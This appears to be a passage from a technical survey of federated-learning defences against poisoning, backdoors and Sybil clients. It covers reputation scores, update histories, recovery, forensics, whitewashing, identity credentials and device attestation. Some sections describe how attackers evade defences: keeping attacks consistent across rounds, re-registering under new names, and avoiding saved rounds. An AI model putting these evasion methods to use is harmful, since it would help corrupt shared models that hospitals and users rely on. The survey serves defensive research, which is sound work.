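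Molodtsov and colleagues included the record because honest gradients are noisy and sometimes increase the loss. Their convergence proof requires only one honest client, which can be the server. But one term in the error bound is proportional to *n* / (β*GT*), where *n* is the number of clients, *G* the number of honest ones and *T* the number of rounds. With ten honest clients out of 100 and β = 0.1, this term is 100 times as large as with only honest clients and no memory. Differences between honest clients' data add an error that does not shrink with more training.

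The trial data may also fail to expose a backdoor. A backdoor can leave accuracy on ordinary examples unchanged, so an update that plants one may still reduce the trial loss and pass the check.

### Attackers that are too consistent

Malicious clients can behave consistently from round to round. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, found that many earlier attacks partly cancel themselves out because the attackers choose a new direction in each round. They kept the direction consistent, so that small effects added up even when a defence weakened them in every round. Their attack broke eight defences, although the attacker did not know which defence the server used or what data the honest clients held. In tests on CIFAR-10, the model's error under a defence that shortens long updates was between 89% and 90%, about the same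 as random guessing among ten classes.

The 2025 version of *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* reports that FLDetector, one of the eight defences, classified every malicious client as honest on all five datasets. Its prediction error measures changes in a client's behaviour, and these attackers changed theirs very little.

Attackers that behave consistently can look more trustworthy than honest clients. The study of the CIFAR-10 backdoor also tested FLDetector against the ALIE attack. On three of five datasets, FLDetector flagged every honest client and none of the attackers. It had evidently separated the two groups perfectly but labelled the more consistent one honest.

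An attack that pushes the model in the same direction every round is easier to detect in the sum of a client's updates. None of the eight defences kept such sums, so the results provide little evidence about SafeguardSGD, which does. Xie and colleagues designed a detector for clients whose updates kept pushing parameters the same way, but attackers could evade it by varying their updates slightly, without weakening the attack much. A stricter detector would risk flagging honest clients with unusual data.

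### Learned trust and short-term memory

Instead of fixing the rules for trust in advance, a server can train a neural network to adjust it. Palit (2025), in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work best in the long run. The server checks each update's direction, its length and its effect on accuracy, and revises its estimate of the probability that the client is malicious. A network then decides whether to raise, lower or hold the client's trust score, which follows the rule

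*TS*(new) = *TS*(old) × (1 − 0.3*A* + 0.2*C*)

where *A* measures how abnormal the update looks and *C* how much it contributes. If both run from 0 to 1, the worst possible update reduces a score of 1 to 0.7, and two perfect updates restore it. A client could attack in every third round without losing trust over time.

Palit tested this on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, five of them taking part in each round and 20% malicious. After 50 rounds, accuracy averaged 61.5%, compared with about 16% for three simpler ways of choosing the actions. But the attackers' backdoor worked 41% of the time, and the AUC for detecting malicious clients was 0.53, barely better than chance.

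The defence did not perform better with the longer record. In a separate set of runs, the backdoor's success rate rose from 1% in the first round to 20% in round 10 and 43% in round 50, while the detection AUC fell from 0.73 to 0.50. The simulation reassigned the malicious role in each round, so some clients may have switched between honest and malicious, which would make their records misleading. The experiments did not include plain averaging, so they do not show how much protection the method added. Training the network requires knowing which clients are malicious and how often the backdoor works. An operator would therefore have to train it in a simulation and rely on real attackers behaving similarly.

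*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* uses a much simpler memory. The server flags a client whose reported loss jumps, or stalls while still high. It then sets that client's counter to *M* and reduces it by one after each round without a new flag. The server gives the client's updates less weight until the counter reaches zero.

The counter helps when the test misses some attacks. Suppose a client attacks in every round and the test catches half its attacks. Without the counter, the client keeps its full weight in half the rounds. With *M* = 5, it keeps its full weight only after five misses in a row, which happens in about 3% of rounds. However, an honest client that the test wrongly flags in 10% of rounds would have reduced weight in 41% of rounds.

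In the published MNIST test, accuracy was 84% with this defence and 41% with plain averaging. The test had only five clients, one of them malicious, and lasted 20 rounds. The results do not separate the effects of the counter and the loss test, and the paper leaves Sybils to future work.

### Repairing the model after late detection

Excluding a client stops its future updates but does not remove the effect of its earlier ones. Cao and colleagues point out that the server cannot simply return to an earlier model, because it does not know when the attack began.

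Replaying the stored updates without the attackers' contributions does not work either. Honest clients computed those updates for the poisoned models they had received, so the updates do not fit the new sequence of models. When Cao and colleagues tried this, the resulting models were little better than random guessing.

After restarting from a fresh model, FedRecover therefore estimates what each remaining client would now send, using the client's stored update and the difference between the old and new models. To limit estimation errors, the server requests real updates from clients in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, and in the last five. It also requests one whenever an estimate contains an unusually large value. Over the 2,000 rounds used for MNIST, the scheduled requests take up about 223 rounds and account for nearly all the work that clients still had to do.

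The server does not have to identify every attacker. Cao and colleagues varied the share of missed attackers from 0% to 50%, and FedRecover usually matched full retraining with the same clients. The exception was plain averaging when the server missed 40% or more of the attackers. However, missed attackers can also poison full retraining, so matching it does not guarantee a clean model. A server with about 1,000 clean, representative examples could instead repair the MNIST model by training on them.

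Some attacks come to light only after the model is in use. FLForensics, the method proposed in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, starts from one input that triggers the attacker's chosen answer. During training, the server saves the global model and the clients' updates in every tenth round. It later uses these checkpoints to calculate how much each client's updates pushed the model towards the wrong answer:

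*s*ᵢ = −Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(*x*, *y*; *w*ₜ) · Δᵢ,ₜ

Here ℓ is the loss for giving answer *y* to input *x*, *w*ₜ is the saved model and ηₜ is the learning rate. The score is high if the client's updates made the wrong answer more likely. Honest clients with many genuine examples of class *y* can also score highly, so the server calculates a second score using a random input. These honest clients push the model towards *y* for both inputs, while attackers do so mainly for the triggering input. The server clusters clients by the two scores to separate attackers from honest clients.

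In tests with five datasets and three attacks, FLForensics classified between 95% and 100% of clients correctly. It also found every attacker when the attackers planted the backdoor only in every fifth round. When they attacked in each round with a probability of 20%, it missed 35% of them, but the backdoor worked only 20% of the time. An attacker that knew which rounds the server saved could avoid attacking in them, so a server would do better to choose those rounds at random and keep them secret.

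Once the server has traced the attackers, it can retrain without them. In one CIFAR-10 test, FLForensics found 18 of 20 attackers, and retraining reduced the attack's success rate from 17.4% to 5.6%. The 150 checkpoints for CIFAR-10 took up 15 GB, but ten were enough to classify 97% of clients correctly. FedRecover's full record of updates takes about ten times as much storage as FLForensics's usual checkpoints. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that keeping these updates could put clients' privacy at risk if someone broke into the server after training.

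## Can the server recognise the same client from one round to the next?

A record of a client's past behaviour helps only if the server can link it to that client's next update. An attacker may prevent this by returning under a new identity, and some honest clients, such as phones, may never return. Some privacy protections also prevent it by hiding which client sent each update.

### What a new name erases

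Most reputation-based defences store something under each client's name. An attacker that registers again leaves it behind.

| Defence | Stored under each name | What a new name erases |
|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold with history | Sum of all updates | The similarity that the Sybils' histories have built up |
| CONTRA | Sum of all updates and a trust score | The accumulated similarity and every penalty |
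| FLARE | A trust score and an average of earlier updates | Every bad verdict |
| SafeguardSGD | Running sums and a list of excluded clients | The accumulated drift and the exclusion itself |
| MUD-HoG | The last few updates and the sum of all updates | The long history that exposes flipped labels |
| FLDetector | The previous update and recent prediction errors | The starting point for the next prediction |
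| FLForensics | Updates from the saved rounds | Nothing, but each account carries only part of the blame |

A new name does not help against defences that keep no individual records on the server, such as single-round FoolsGold, FLGuard and worker momentum.

### Sybils that stay and Sybils that leave

In a 2020 paper, Fung and colleagues classified Sybils by their data, their coordination and how long they stay. Clones train on identical data, act-alikes train on different data, and clowns make up their updates without data. Sybils may act independently, exchange information occasionally (a swarm) or synchronise in every round (puppets). Remainers join and stay, while churners join, leave and rejoin.

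Remainers, which stay in the system, can build up a good reputation before they attack. Churners, which leave and rejoin, can stop the server from linking their behaviour across sessions. Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold against clones that remain and attempt targeted poisoning. They knew of no attack or defence in federated learning that used churn, and they marked every combination involving churners as unexplored.

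FoolsGold's formula suggests that Sybils could evade its use of past updates by registering again under new names. Suppose the shared component of two Sybils' updates is a tenth as long as their random noise, and honest clients' updates don't resemble any other client's. Both Sybils keep full weight for about 60 rounds, until their summed updates become too similar. If both registered again every 60 rounds, they would keep full weight throughout training, and each would need 50 names over 3,000 rounds.

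The server could keep the histories of abandoned accounts and compare newcomers with them. This would not catch the two Sybils above, since no history would cover more than 60 rounds, but it could expose Sybils that push harder. It could also penalise an honest phone whose owner reinstalls the app. The phone would still hold the same data, so its updates would come to resemble those of its old account, and FoolsGold would treat the two accounts as colluding.

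### Whitewashing and the cost of distrust

Whitewashing means discarding a bad record by taking a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analysed it with online forums and auction sites in mind. In their model, players meet at random in pairs and choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both defect, neither gets anything. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the history attached to each name. In every period, a fraction α of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

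If names are permanent, a simple rule keeps everyone cooperating: cooperate with newcomers, and defect only against players who broke the rule in the previous period. The rule fails when players can change names freely, because a player can cheat and then return as a newcomer. Everybody could instead stop cooperating after any defection, but then a single mistake would end cooperation for the whole community.

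A more stable solution is to make newcomers pay dues. Established players sometimes defect against newcomers, who cooperate anyway because they will do better once they have a good record. A cheat who takes a new name has to pay again. The average payoff per period is then about

1 − α / (2 − α)

compared with 1 under full cooperation. It is 0.995 if 1% of players leave each period, 0.947 if 10% do and 0.889 if 20% do. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does substantially better in a large population where a few players are malicious or make mistakes. Their proof covers values of α below 0.3.

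The server therefore penalises honest newcomers because they might be returning offenders. The total penalty per period rises with turnover, so it is greater in federations whose clients seldom return. If a typical client takes part once, its probation lasts for its entire membership. Low initial weights also waste data, since nobody benefits from an honest update that the server ignores. Friedman and Resnick similarly found that letting newcomers start with low stakes is less efficient than requiring dues that benefit established players.

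The model assumes that each player uses only one name at a time, so it leaves out a Sybil attacker's main advantage. An adversary with a thousand names would have to pay dues on all of them, but could then attack with all of them at once.

An entry fee could replace the dues, but a fee high enough to deter a wealthy attacker might keep out poorer honest participants. Friedman and Resnick also proposed a certificate that each person can obtain only once, which is a form of verified credential.

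### Where a newcomer's score should start

CONTRA gives every new client a reputation of 1, the highest possible score, so any client that has fallen below 1 gains by registering again. A client at 0.5 needs at least five good verdicts to return to 1, whereas registering under a new name restores its score immediately and clears its update history. Awan and colleagues chose the starting value to give every client the same initial chance of selection. That is reasonable for a fixed set of clients, but in an open federation a client can largely avoid the penalty by re-registering.

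Giving newcomers a lower starting score makes whitewashing less attractive, because the attacker needs more accounts. In the design by Muñoz-González and colleagues, a newcomer has a score of 0.5, while a client with ten good verdicts has 0.81. If both declare equally large datasets, an attacker that registers again after every attack has about 62% of that client's weight, and can make up the difference with 1.6 times as many accounts. If newcomers started at 0.05, the attacker would need about 16 times as many. A low starting score still does not prevent the attack if accounts are free.

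The server could limit the combined weight of all newcomers, but an attacker could then register thousands of accounts and take most of that weight, leaving honest newcomers with almost no influence.

A low starting score does no harm if all clients begin together, because the server uses their relative weights. But it puts clients that join later at a disadvantage. A hospital that joins in round 50 with records of a rare disease may have the least influence in the federation even if its data is the most useful.

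*OpenCLAW-Nexus* also lets clients vote on whether to accept a new model and weights their votes by reputation, so newly created Sybils have almost no influence on the result. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (2026) scores clients by how consistently a robust filter accepts their updates, using a moving average stabilised by a warm-up phase. Neither kind of reputation is very informative until a client has returned several times.

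### How many observations the server gets

The average number of observations per client is the number of clients per round times the number of rounds, divided by the total number of clients.

| Federation | Clients | Clients per round | Rounds | Average observations per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONTRA's MNIST test | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Example of a phone fleet | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
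| Example of an institutional federation | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 |

A server can judge a client much more accurately after ten observations than after one. The earlier test flags 60% of malicious updates and 10% of honest ones, so a server that relies on a single verdict can catch only 60% of malicious clients and wrongly excludes 10% of honest ones. If it collects ten verdicts on each client and excludes those with four or more flags, it catches about 95% of malicious clients and wrongly excludes about 1% of honest ones.

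The server observes each phone in the fleet once on average, but if it selects phones at random, about 37% never take part, 37% take part once and 26% take part more than once. Over all of training, about 63% of updates come from phones the server has not seen before. An adversary with 1,000 of the million phones would get about one malicious update into each round, usually from an account with no record.

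These figures are realistic. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives typical ranges of a million to ten billion devices, 50 to 5,000 devices per round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds. Even the most favourable combination gives an average of 50 observations per device, far fewer than the 400 needed to detect the small constant shift described earlier.

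Sampling clients also makes Sybils harder to compare in a small federation. In a federation like CONTRA's, if the server chose clients at random, two particular Sybils would appear in the same round only about once in 100 rounds, so a defence that compares updates within each round would rarely compare theirs. A server that stores clients' histories can compare Sybils even if they never take part in the same round, provided they keep the same identifiers.

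### What the records take up

At four bytes each, a million trust scores take only 4 MB. An update history is as large as the model, or the part of it that the server compares. The MNIST softmax classifier has 7,850 parameters, so one history takes 31,400 bytes and a million take about 31 GB, which is manageable. But a million full histories for VGGNet11, which has 128 million parameters, would take about 512 TB.

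Comparing 1,000 participants with a million stored histories would also require about a billion similarity calculations per round. Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023) argue in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* that FoolsGold's storage and comparisons limit its scale. When they timed the comparisons on a small image network, the experiment used all the memory they had allocated. They propose a network without a central server, in which each participant examines its neighbours' models and passes some information on. This spreads the work, but each participant sees much less of the federation than a central server would.

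For a large phone fleet running a small model, storage is probably not the main obstacle. Most of the 31 GB would hold histories with at most one update.

### Phone fleets and institutions

Storing information about clients between rounds suits federations of organisations much better than fleets of phones and other devices. In a fleet, as Avent and colleagues describe it, the server does not use client identifiers, and a device will probably take part only once in a training task. At least 5% of the devices in a round may drop out, for example because their batteries run low. A federation of organisations typically has between two and 100 members, and the server can address each one by name and keep information about it between rounds. For these federations, *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) recommends algorithms that store information about clients, because most clients take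 part in most rounds.

The server also has less choice of clients in a fleet of phones. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) explains that phones train only when local conditions allow it, such as when they are idle and on an unmetered network. A server that prefers clients with good reputations can choose only among the phones available at the time.

The clients that a reputation-based defence can track most easily may also be the least likely to attack. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar et al., 2021) argues that banks and hospitals are unlikely to manipulate updates directly, because they have contracts with one another and use professionally maintained software. A persistent attack could still come from compromised staff or systems, but there is little need to defend against large numbers of fake hospitals unless the federation is careless about whom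 it admits.

Shejwalkar and colleagues think an attacker targeting a fleet of phones could realistically corrupt the data on at most 0.1% of devices, or take over the training software on at most 0.01%. Many attack studies assume 20% or more. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy or break into the phones, avoid detection and keep the malicious code compatible with the app.

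The percentages in Shejwalkar and colleagues' study are less reassuring for smaller fleets. In a fleet of a million phones, 0.01% is 100 phones, which would cost $2,500 at the study's price of about $25 each, not counting the engineering work. The same share of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million. The study also assumes that other safeguards stop Sybils. If an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend that the provider fix its device checks before deploying federated learning.

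Their experiments found that defences without memory were usually sufficient against untargeted poisoning at these levels. Plain averaging lost two points of accuracy or less when 0.1% of clients had poisoned data, but ten points on FEMNIST when 0.01% manipulated their updates directly. Robust aggregation rules lost less than one point in most settings, even with 1% malicious clients, and limiting the length of each update worked about as well as more complicated rules. These results do not cover backdoors, and robust aggregation rules did not reliably stop optimised backdoors in the BackFed benchmark.

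Newer evidence from Google also suggests that servers collect only a short record of each phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's previous system for training models for Gboard, the Android keyboard. The system let each phone contribute only once in a set period, such as 144 hours. With a 144-hour limit, a phone could contribute at most twice in a ten-day training run, the upper end of the 2019 range.

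Google limited repeat contributions to provide differential privacy, a guarantee that the finished model would be nearly the same whether or not any one phone had taken part. The guarantee is stronger when each phone contributes fewer times and at longer intervals. This conflicts with reputation systems, which work better when clients contribute often because each contribution provides more evidence about the client.

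### Secure aggregation and anonymity

Secure aggregation hides each update from the server, even if the server knows who sent it. In a simplified version with two clients and one parameter, the clients agree on a secret random number, say 17. The first client has an update of 3 and sends 3 + 17 = 20. The second has an update of 5 and sends 5 − 17 = −12. The server adds the two messages and gets the total, 8, but cannot tell that the updates were 3 and 5.

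With larger vectors and more clients, the server still gets only a sum. It cannot calculate the cosine similarity between two clients' updates, add a client's update to a history or measure that client's prediction error. According to the 2024 paper by Daly and colleagues, Google has used secure aggregation with thousands of phones per round, including for Gboard, so the conflict affects deployed systems.

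The server can still judge the combined result and raise or lower the reputation of everyone who took part, as *Fast, Private, and Protected* does. This works poorly when rounds include many clients. If 0.1% of clients are malicious and the server picks 1,000 at random, about 63% of rounds contain at least one attacker. If one attacker were enough to spoil a round, honest clients would lose reputation in about 63% of their rounds and attackers in all of theirs. To tell the two groups apart, the server would need each client to take part in several rounds, which phones seldom do.

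When clients participate anonymously, the server can read each update and run checks within the round, but it cannot add the results to a lasting record for each client.

### Scoring updates without reading them

Cai, Han and Meng (2025), in *VFEFL*, used encryption to let a server judge each client without seeing its model. The server needs a small, clean dataset of its own. A round works as follows:

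1. The server trains a baseline model *W*₀ on the clean data.
2. Each client trains its own model *W*ᵢ and calculates a weight, *y*ᵢ = (*W*ᵢ · *W*₀) / (*W*ᵢ · *W*ᵢ). Clients with a negative weight do not count.
3. The client encrypts its model and sends it with *y*ᵢ and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the client calculated the weight correctly without revealing the model.
4. The server checks the proofs, decrypts only the weighted sum of the models and rescales it to the length of *W*₀.

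The formula also prevents clients from gaining influence by enlarging their models. If a client multiplies its model by 100, its weight becomes 100 times smaller, so its contribution to the sum stays the same.

In tests on MNIST, malicious clients that sent random models lowered accuracy by less than 0.1% when they made up 20% of all clients. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker, since it allows the final model to be up to twice as far from the ideal model as a model with every parameter set to zero.

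The method was also slow. In one MNIST round on an ordinary computer, a client took 99 seconds to train and another 88 seconds to encrypt its model and prepare the proofs. The server took 594 seconds to check the encrypted models and 1,015 seconds to combine them. At that speed, the server's work for 100 rounds would take about 45 hours, which might be acceptable for a few hospitals but probably not for a fleet of phones.

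Cai and colleagues calculate a new weight in each round and keep no reputation. But the server learns *y*ᵢ for every client, so it could average these values into a trust score if clients kept the same names between rounds. It could not use these values to reconstruct the sums of updates that FoolsGold and SafeguardSGD compare.

Younesi and colleagues chose a simpler approach for FLARE. Each client limits the length of its update and adds random noise before sending it, and the server scores the noisy version. The noise also hides small attacks. If the noise triples the total standard deviation of the updates, the server needs nine times as many rounds to detect a constant malicious shift. Malicious clients can also leave the noise out.

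A long record also weakens privacy that relies on added noise. Summing many updates from one client averages out the noise, which lets the server detect an attacker but also shows it more about an honest client's data. To keep the same level of privacy over more rounds, clients would have to add more noise to each update.

Google's newer system uses enclaves, protected environments on the server whose memory the operator cannot read. According to Daly and colleagues, phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates. Only enclaves running a program from a published list can decrypt the data, and all training happens inside them. Google now uses the system for Gboard, whose models have become more accurate and have stronger privacy guarantees.

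A client in this system can still poison its data but cannot forge an update, because the enclave calculates the updates itself. A reputation defence could in principle run inside the enclave and hide individual records from the operator. The program is public, so attackers could read the defence's code, but the operator could supply settings such as thresholds privately. The protection also depends on enclave hardware, which has known security weaknesses, and phones must send their encrypted data off the device. The program would still need a way to tell whether uploads came from many people or from one.

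## Verifying identities before scoring behaviour

FoolsGold and trust scores are meant to limit the damage after an adversary's accounts have joined. An identity gate works earlier by accepting updates only from clients that hold a verified credential.

### What updates cannot reveal

Suppose fifty clinics each train honestly on 200 patient records. An adversary with 10,000 similar records could divide them among fifty accounts and train each account in the same way. The server would receive the same kind of updates in both cases, so it could not distinguish them with any similarity measure or trust score. The adversary could build up fifty good reputations and then attack with all of them at once. In *SybilGuard*, Yu et al. (2008) raised this objection to reputation systems in peer-to-peer networks. They added that the damage from the attack can far exceed the benefit of the earlier good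 behaviour, as when a participant stores another user's backup and later deletes it.

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that it is hard to tell unknown participants apart without an authority that vouches for their identities. His model favours the defender, since every message arrives and everyone can use public-key cryptography. A participant can therefore prove that it is the same one as before. But anyone can generate any number of keys, so several keys may belong to the same participant.

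Without an authority to verify identities, two clients can prove directly that they are distinct only by completing a task that one of them could not complete alone. A server might ask each newcomer to solve a puzzle that takes an hour on the weakest phone used by an honest participant. An attacker whose machine is 1,000 times as powerful as that phone could solve 1,000 puzzles in the same hour and register 1,000 clients. If newcomers can join at different times, the attacker can keep reusing the machine to register any number of clients.

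An attacker can still create false identities when existing members vouch for newcomers. If a newcomer needs ten members to vouch for it, an attacker that gets ten accounts accepted can use them to vouch for any number of others. If members check newcomers at different times, even an attacker with only the weakest machine could present a different identity to each group of ten, getting 100 identities accepted in a system with 1,000 honest members.

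Douceur concluded that resource tests and vouching can verify identities only if all participants have nearly equal resources, all identities are checked at the same time, and a newcomer needs more vouchers than there are faulty participants. He considered these conditions unrealistic in a large system. A federated learning server coordinates training centrally, but it faces the same problem unless it has outside information about its clients. Their computing power varies widely, they join at different times, and an update does not prove that a client did any work.

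However, the result limits only what a server can learn about the number of attackers. FoolsGold, for example, contained identical Sybils by giving them no weight, without knowing who controlled them. The case for checking identities is strongest when the adversary can choose both the number of accounts and what each one sends. In the hospital study, every content-based defence failed against at least one kind of Sybil once Sybils made up half the clients.

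According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate Sybils completely, but Douceur gave no method for ensuring that each entity gets exactly one identity. Any identity check therefore depends on someone outside the system enforcing that rule well.

### Keeping excluded clients out

Szeląg, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning*, dealt with a narrower problem, malicious clients that reconnect with a new attack after the server has disconnected them. They used identity-based identification, in which a client's secret key is derived from its identity, so the server does not need separate certificates. A client joins as follows:

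1. The server generates a pair of master keys, one public and one secret.
2. The client sends its identity and a commitment, a value calculated from that identity and a random number.
3. The server derives the client's secret key from the identity and the master keys, and sends it to the client with a random challenge.
4. The client uses its key to answer the challenge.
5. The server checks the answer against the identity and the commitment.

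The server remembers the identities of the clients it has disconnected and refuses to authenticate them again.

In the experiment, 20 clients trained a small network for 50 rounds to predict diabetes from health survey responses. The malicious clients began by sending random noise. Whenever the server disconnected one, that client immediately tried to reconnect and switched to the stealthier ALIE attack. Szeląg and colleagues tested two aggregation rules, with and without identification.

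| Aggregation rule | Final accuracy without identification | Final accuracy with identification |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 50.5% | 74.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 58.1% | 74.6% |

Krum ended up performing no better than chance without identification, but training under it was steady throughout when identification was used. Accuracy under the trimmed mean fluctuated at first because that rule missed some malicious clients.

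Permanent exclusion makes false alarms more harmful. If a test wrongly flagged 1% of honest updates at random and the server banned clients after one flag, it would ban about 39% of honest clients within 50 rounds.

The scheme also does not verify who is behind an identity. In the published protocol, the server derives a key for whatever identity the client announces. Szeląg and colleagues assume identities are hard to change, which they expect of some cloud systems. If a banned client could make up a new identity, it would get a new key and rejoin.

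### An identity gate for hospitals

Hospitals are easier to identify because public authorities license them. Tertulino and colleagues used this to build an identity gate, which works in these steps:

1. A hospital shows its licence and accreditation to an issuer, such as a licensing board, a health ministry or the federation's governing body.
2. If the documents are in order, the issuer signs a credential that links the hospital's address on a blockchain to an issue date and an expiry date.
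3. The hospital passes the credential to a registry, a program that runs on the blockchain. The registry checks the signature and the dates, then authorises the address.
4. In each round, the hospital trains the model and sends the registry a commitment, in this case a SHA-256 digest of its trained model. The digest is a short fingerprint that changes if any parameter changes. The registry rejects commitments from unauthorised addresses.
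5. The hospital sends the model itself directly to the server. The server recalculates the digest and discards any model that does not match an admitted commitment.
6. If the issuer revokes the credential, the registry rejects all later commitments from that hospital. A commitment it has already admitted still counts in that round.

The commitment prevents anyone from replacing a hospital's model after the registry has recorded it, or from passing off a model as another hospital's. Old credentials remain visible on the blockchain, so the registry accepts only credentials issued after a hospital's last revocation. Otherwise, anyone could restore a revoked hospital's access by resubmitting its old credential.

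Tertulino and colleagues prove that no client without a valid credential can influence the model if the issuer is honest and keeps its signing key safe, the cryptography is secure, the blockchain records transactions reliably, and the server follows the protocol. They note that the proof covers access control and does not guarantee that admitted updates are good.

The test results matched the proof. Sybils submitted 15,785 commitments during training, and the registry admitted none. In separate tests, it also rejected forged, expired, revoked and borrowed credentials. The training runs used a simpler registry in which the issuer enters approved addresses itself. Three of the 31,500 commitments from credentialed hospitals went unrecorded, probably because of temporary errors in the test system.

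### Hospitals that pass the gate and then attack

The gate cannot stop a hospital that has a valid credential and poisons its own updates. Tertulino and colleagues tested this by having the largest one or two of the ten hospitals invert the outcomes in their own data from round 10. The table shows the average AUC after 50 rounds when the server combined admitted updates by plain averaging or by the median.

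| Attackers | Gate with averaging | Gate with median |
|---|---|---|
| 15 Sybils without credentials | 0.873 | 0.893 |
| One credentialed hospital | 0.746 | 0.894 |
| Two credentialed hospitals | 0.411 | 0.893 |

Without an attack, the gate with averaging scored 0.874, so 15 Sybils had practically no effect on it. Two credentialed insider hospitals did far more damage, although results varied widely, with the three runs ending at 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204. These hospitals had the most data, so averaging gave them the most weight.

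The median alone failed when Sybils made up half the clients. It worked behind the gate because the gate kept the Sybils out, leaving at most two attackers among ten hospitals. Tertulino and colleagues therefore recommend combining the gate with a robust aggregation rule. They did not test the defence against insiders who have a specific target or who coordinate to avoid detection. The median would also fail if attackers controlled more than half of the credentialed hospitals.

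### The price of a public record

Recording a commitment took about 50 milliseconds on a local test blockchain, or 1% of the five seconds a hospital spent training in each round. Public networks are slower. Confirmation took about 10.6 seconds on an Ethereum test network, about twice as long as the training, and 1.2 seconds on a test network for Arbitrum, a service that processes transactions separately and posts compressed data to Ethereum.

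Tertulino and colleagues estimate that a round with ten hospitals would cost about $28 on Ethereum's main network, or $2,812 for 100 rounds. On Arbitrum, 100 rounds would cost about $14, not counting a separate data fee. Model size doesn't affect the cost, because the blockchain stores only the digest. But fees vary widely, and at a twentieth of the assumed transaction price, a round on Ethereum would cost $1.41.

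A federation can avoid most of this overhead by having the issuer sign ordinary digital certificates and the server admit only clients that hold one. Tertulino and colleagues acknowledge that this would exclude Sybils just as well. The blockchain lets every hospital check which updates the registry admitted and lets several servers share the same list, which is useful if the hospitals do not want to trust a single operator. If they already trust one, certificates are simpler and add less overhead.

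### Objections to identity checks

This approach requires everyone to trust the issuer. A corrupt or careless issuer could approve hospitals that do not exist, allowing Sybil clients to join again. A public registry cannot prevent this, but it lets members see every approval and question the ones they do not recognise. Even an honest issuer has to decide what counts as one participant. If it grants a credential for every licence, a company that owns five hospitals could get five credentials.

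Attackers can also take over identities that are already approved. Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues (2026) found in *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning* that a federated learning server accepted a client using another device's stolen key, because it treated having a credential as proof of identity. Supporters of identity checks can reply that stealing a credential is harder than opening an account, and that an attacker must do it again for each extra client. Without identity checks, an attacker needs only a short script to create enough accounts to outnumber ten honest hospitals, whereas with them it has to deceive the credential issuer repeatedly or break into several hospitals. The issuer can also revoke a stolen credential, but only after someone notices the theft.

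Identity verification also has drawbacks for honest clients. A clinic cannot join if the issuer does not recognise its regulator, however useful its data. The registry also records which address took part in each round, and the issuer knows which hospital owns each address. Zero-knowledge proofs could let a hospital show that it is on the approved list without revealing which member it is. Tertulino and colleagues released code for such proofs but did not evaluate it. If the proofs made it impossible to link a hospital's activity across rounds, the server could not track its reputation. Friedman and Resnick proposed a certificate that each participant can obtain only once, which could instead give each hospital one lasting pseudonym.

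Verifying identities is easier to justify for a federation of hospitals, which usually knows whom it wants to admit, than for an open research project.

### Checking phones instead of people

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes a Google system designed to let phones take part anonymously, so it could not check users' identities. It used remote attestation instead. The phone sends the server signed evidence about its hardware and software, and the server admits it only if the device and the app are genuine.

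This still relies on an authority. Douceur pointed out that systems based on keys built into hardware implicitly trust whoever manages those keys. For phones, that is mainly Google or Apple. According to the Android Developers Blog (2025), Google's current service can check whether a device is certified, the app is unmodified and the phone has recent security updates.

Attestation makes it harder to run thousands of simulated phones on one computer. But it does not show how many people are involved, since one person can buy many cheap phones.

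One device might also serve many accounts. Apple's *Assessing fraud risk* describes a count of the keys attested for an app on a device over the past 30 days. A high count may mean that a compromised phone is serving many copies of the app. The count also rises when an honest user reinstalls the app, because the old key does not survive. A server that identified clients by their keys would then lose that client's record.

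Google's *Detect repeat abuse using device recall (beta)* describes a way to make exclusion last on Android. An app's developer can store three bits of data for each device on Google's servers. The data survives a factory reset, and Google keeps it for three years after the last use without revealing the device's identity to the developer. Three bits can represent eight labels, so a federated learning server could in principle store a rough trust level as well as a ban. It would eventually have to clear old labels, because people sell their phones. It would also have to identify which phone to label, which is difficult if secure aggregation hides individual updates.

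Stricter checks exclude more honest users. On Android 13 and later, Google's strongest verdict requires a security update within the past year. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* estimates that this requirement reduced the number of strong verdicts by about 14.5%. A federation that required the strongest verdict would lose data from phones without a recent update, whose owners may differ from people with newer phones.

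Attestation can also fail. The *Mobile Device Vulnerability Management Concept*, which Germany's interior ministry published for a digital identity wallet, notes that leaked attestation keys regularly circulate before Google revokes them. It adds that outsiders cannot tell how Google reaches some of its verdicts, and that requesting Apple's count could let Apple track users.

| | Institutional credential | Phone attestation |
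|---|---|---|
| What it shows | An issuer has approved this institution | A genuine device is running the genuine app |
| What another Sybil costs | Deceiving the issuer or compromising a member | Buying or compromising another phone |
| Whom the server trusts | A licensing board, ministry or governing body | Mainly Google or Apple |
| How a record can last | The issuer can link it to the institution | Up to three bits per device on Android |
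| Which honest clients it may exclude | Institutions without a recognised licence | Phones that are old or have modified software |

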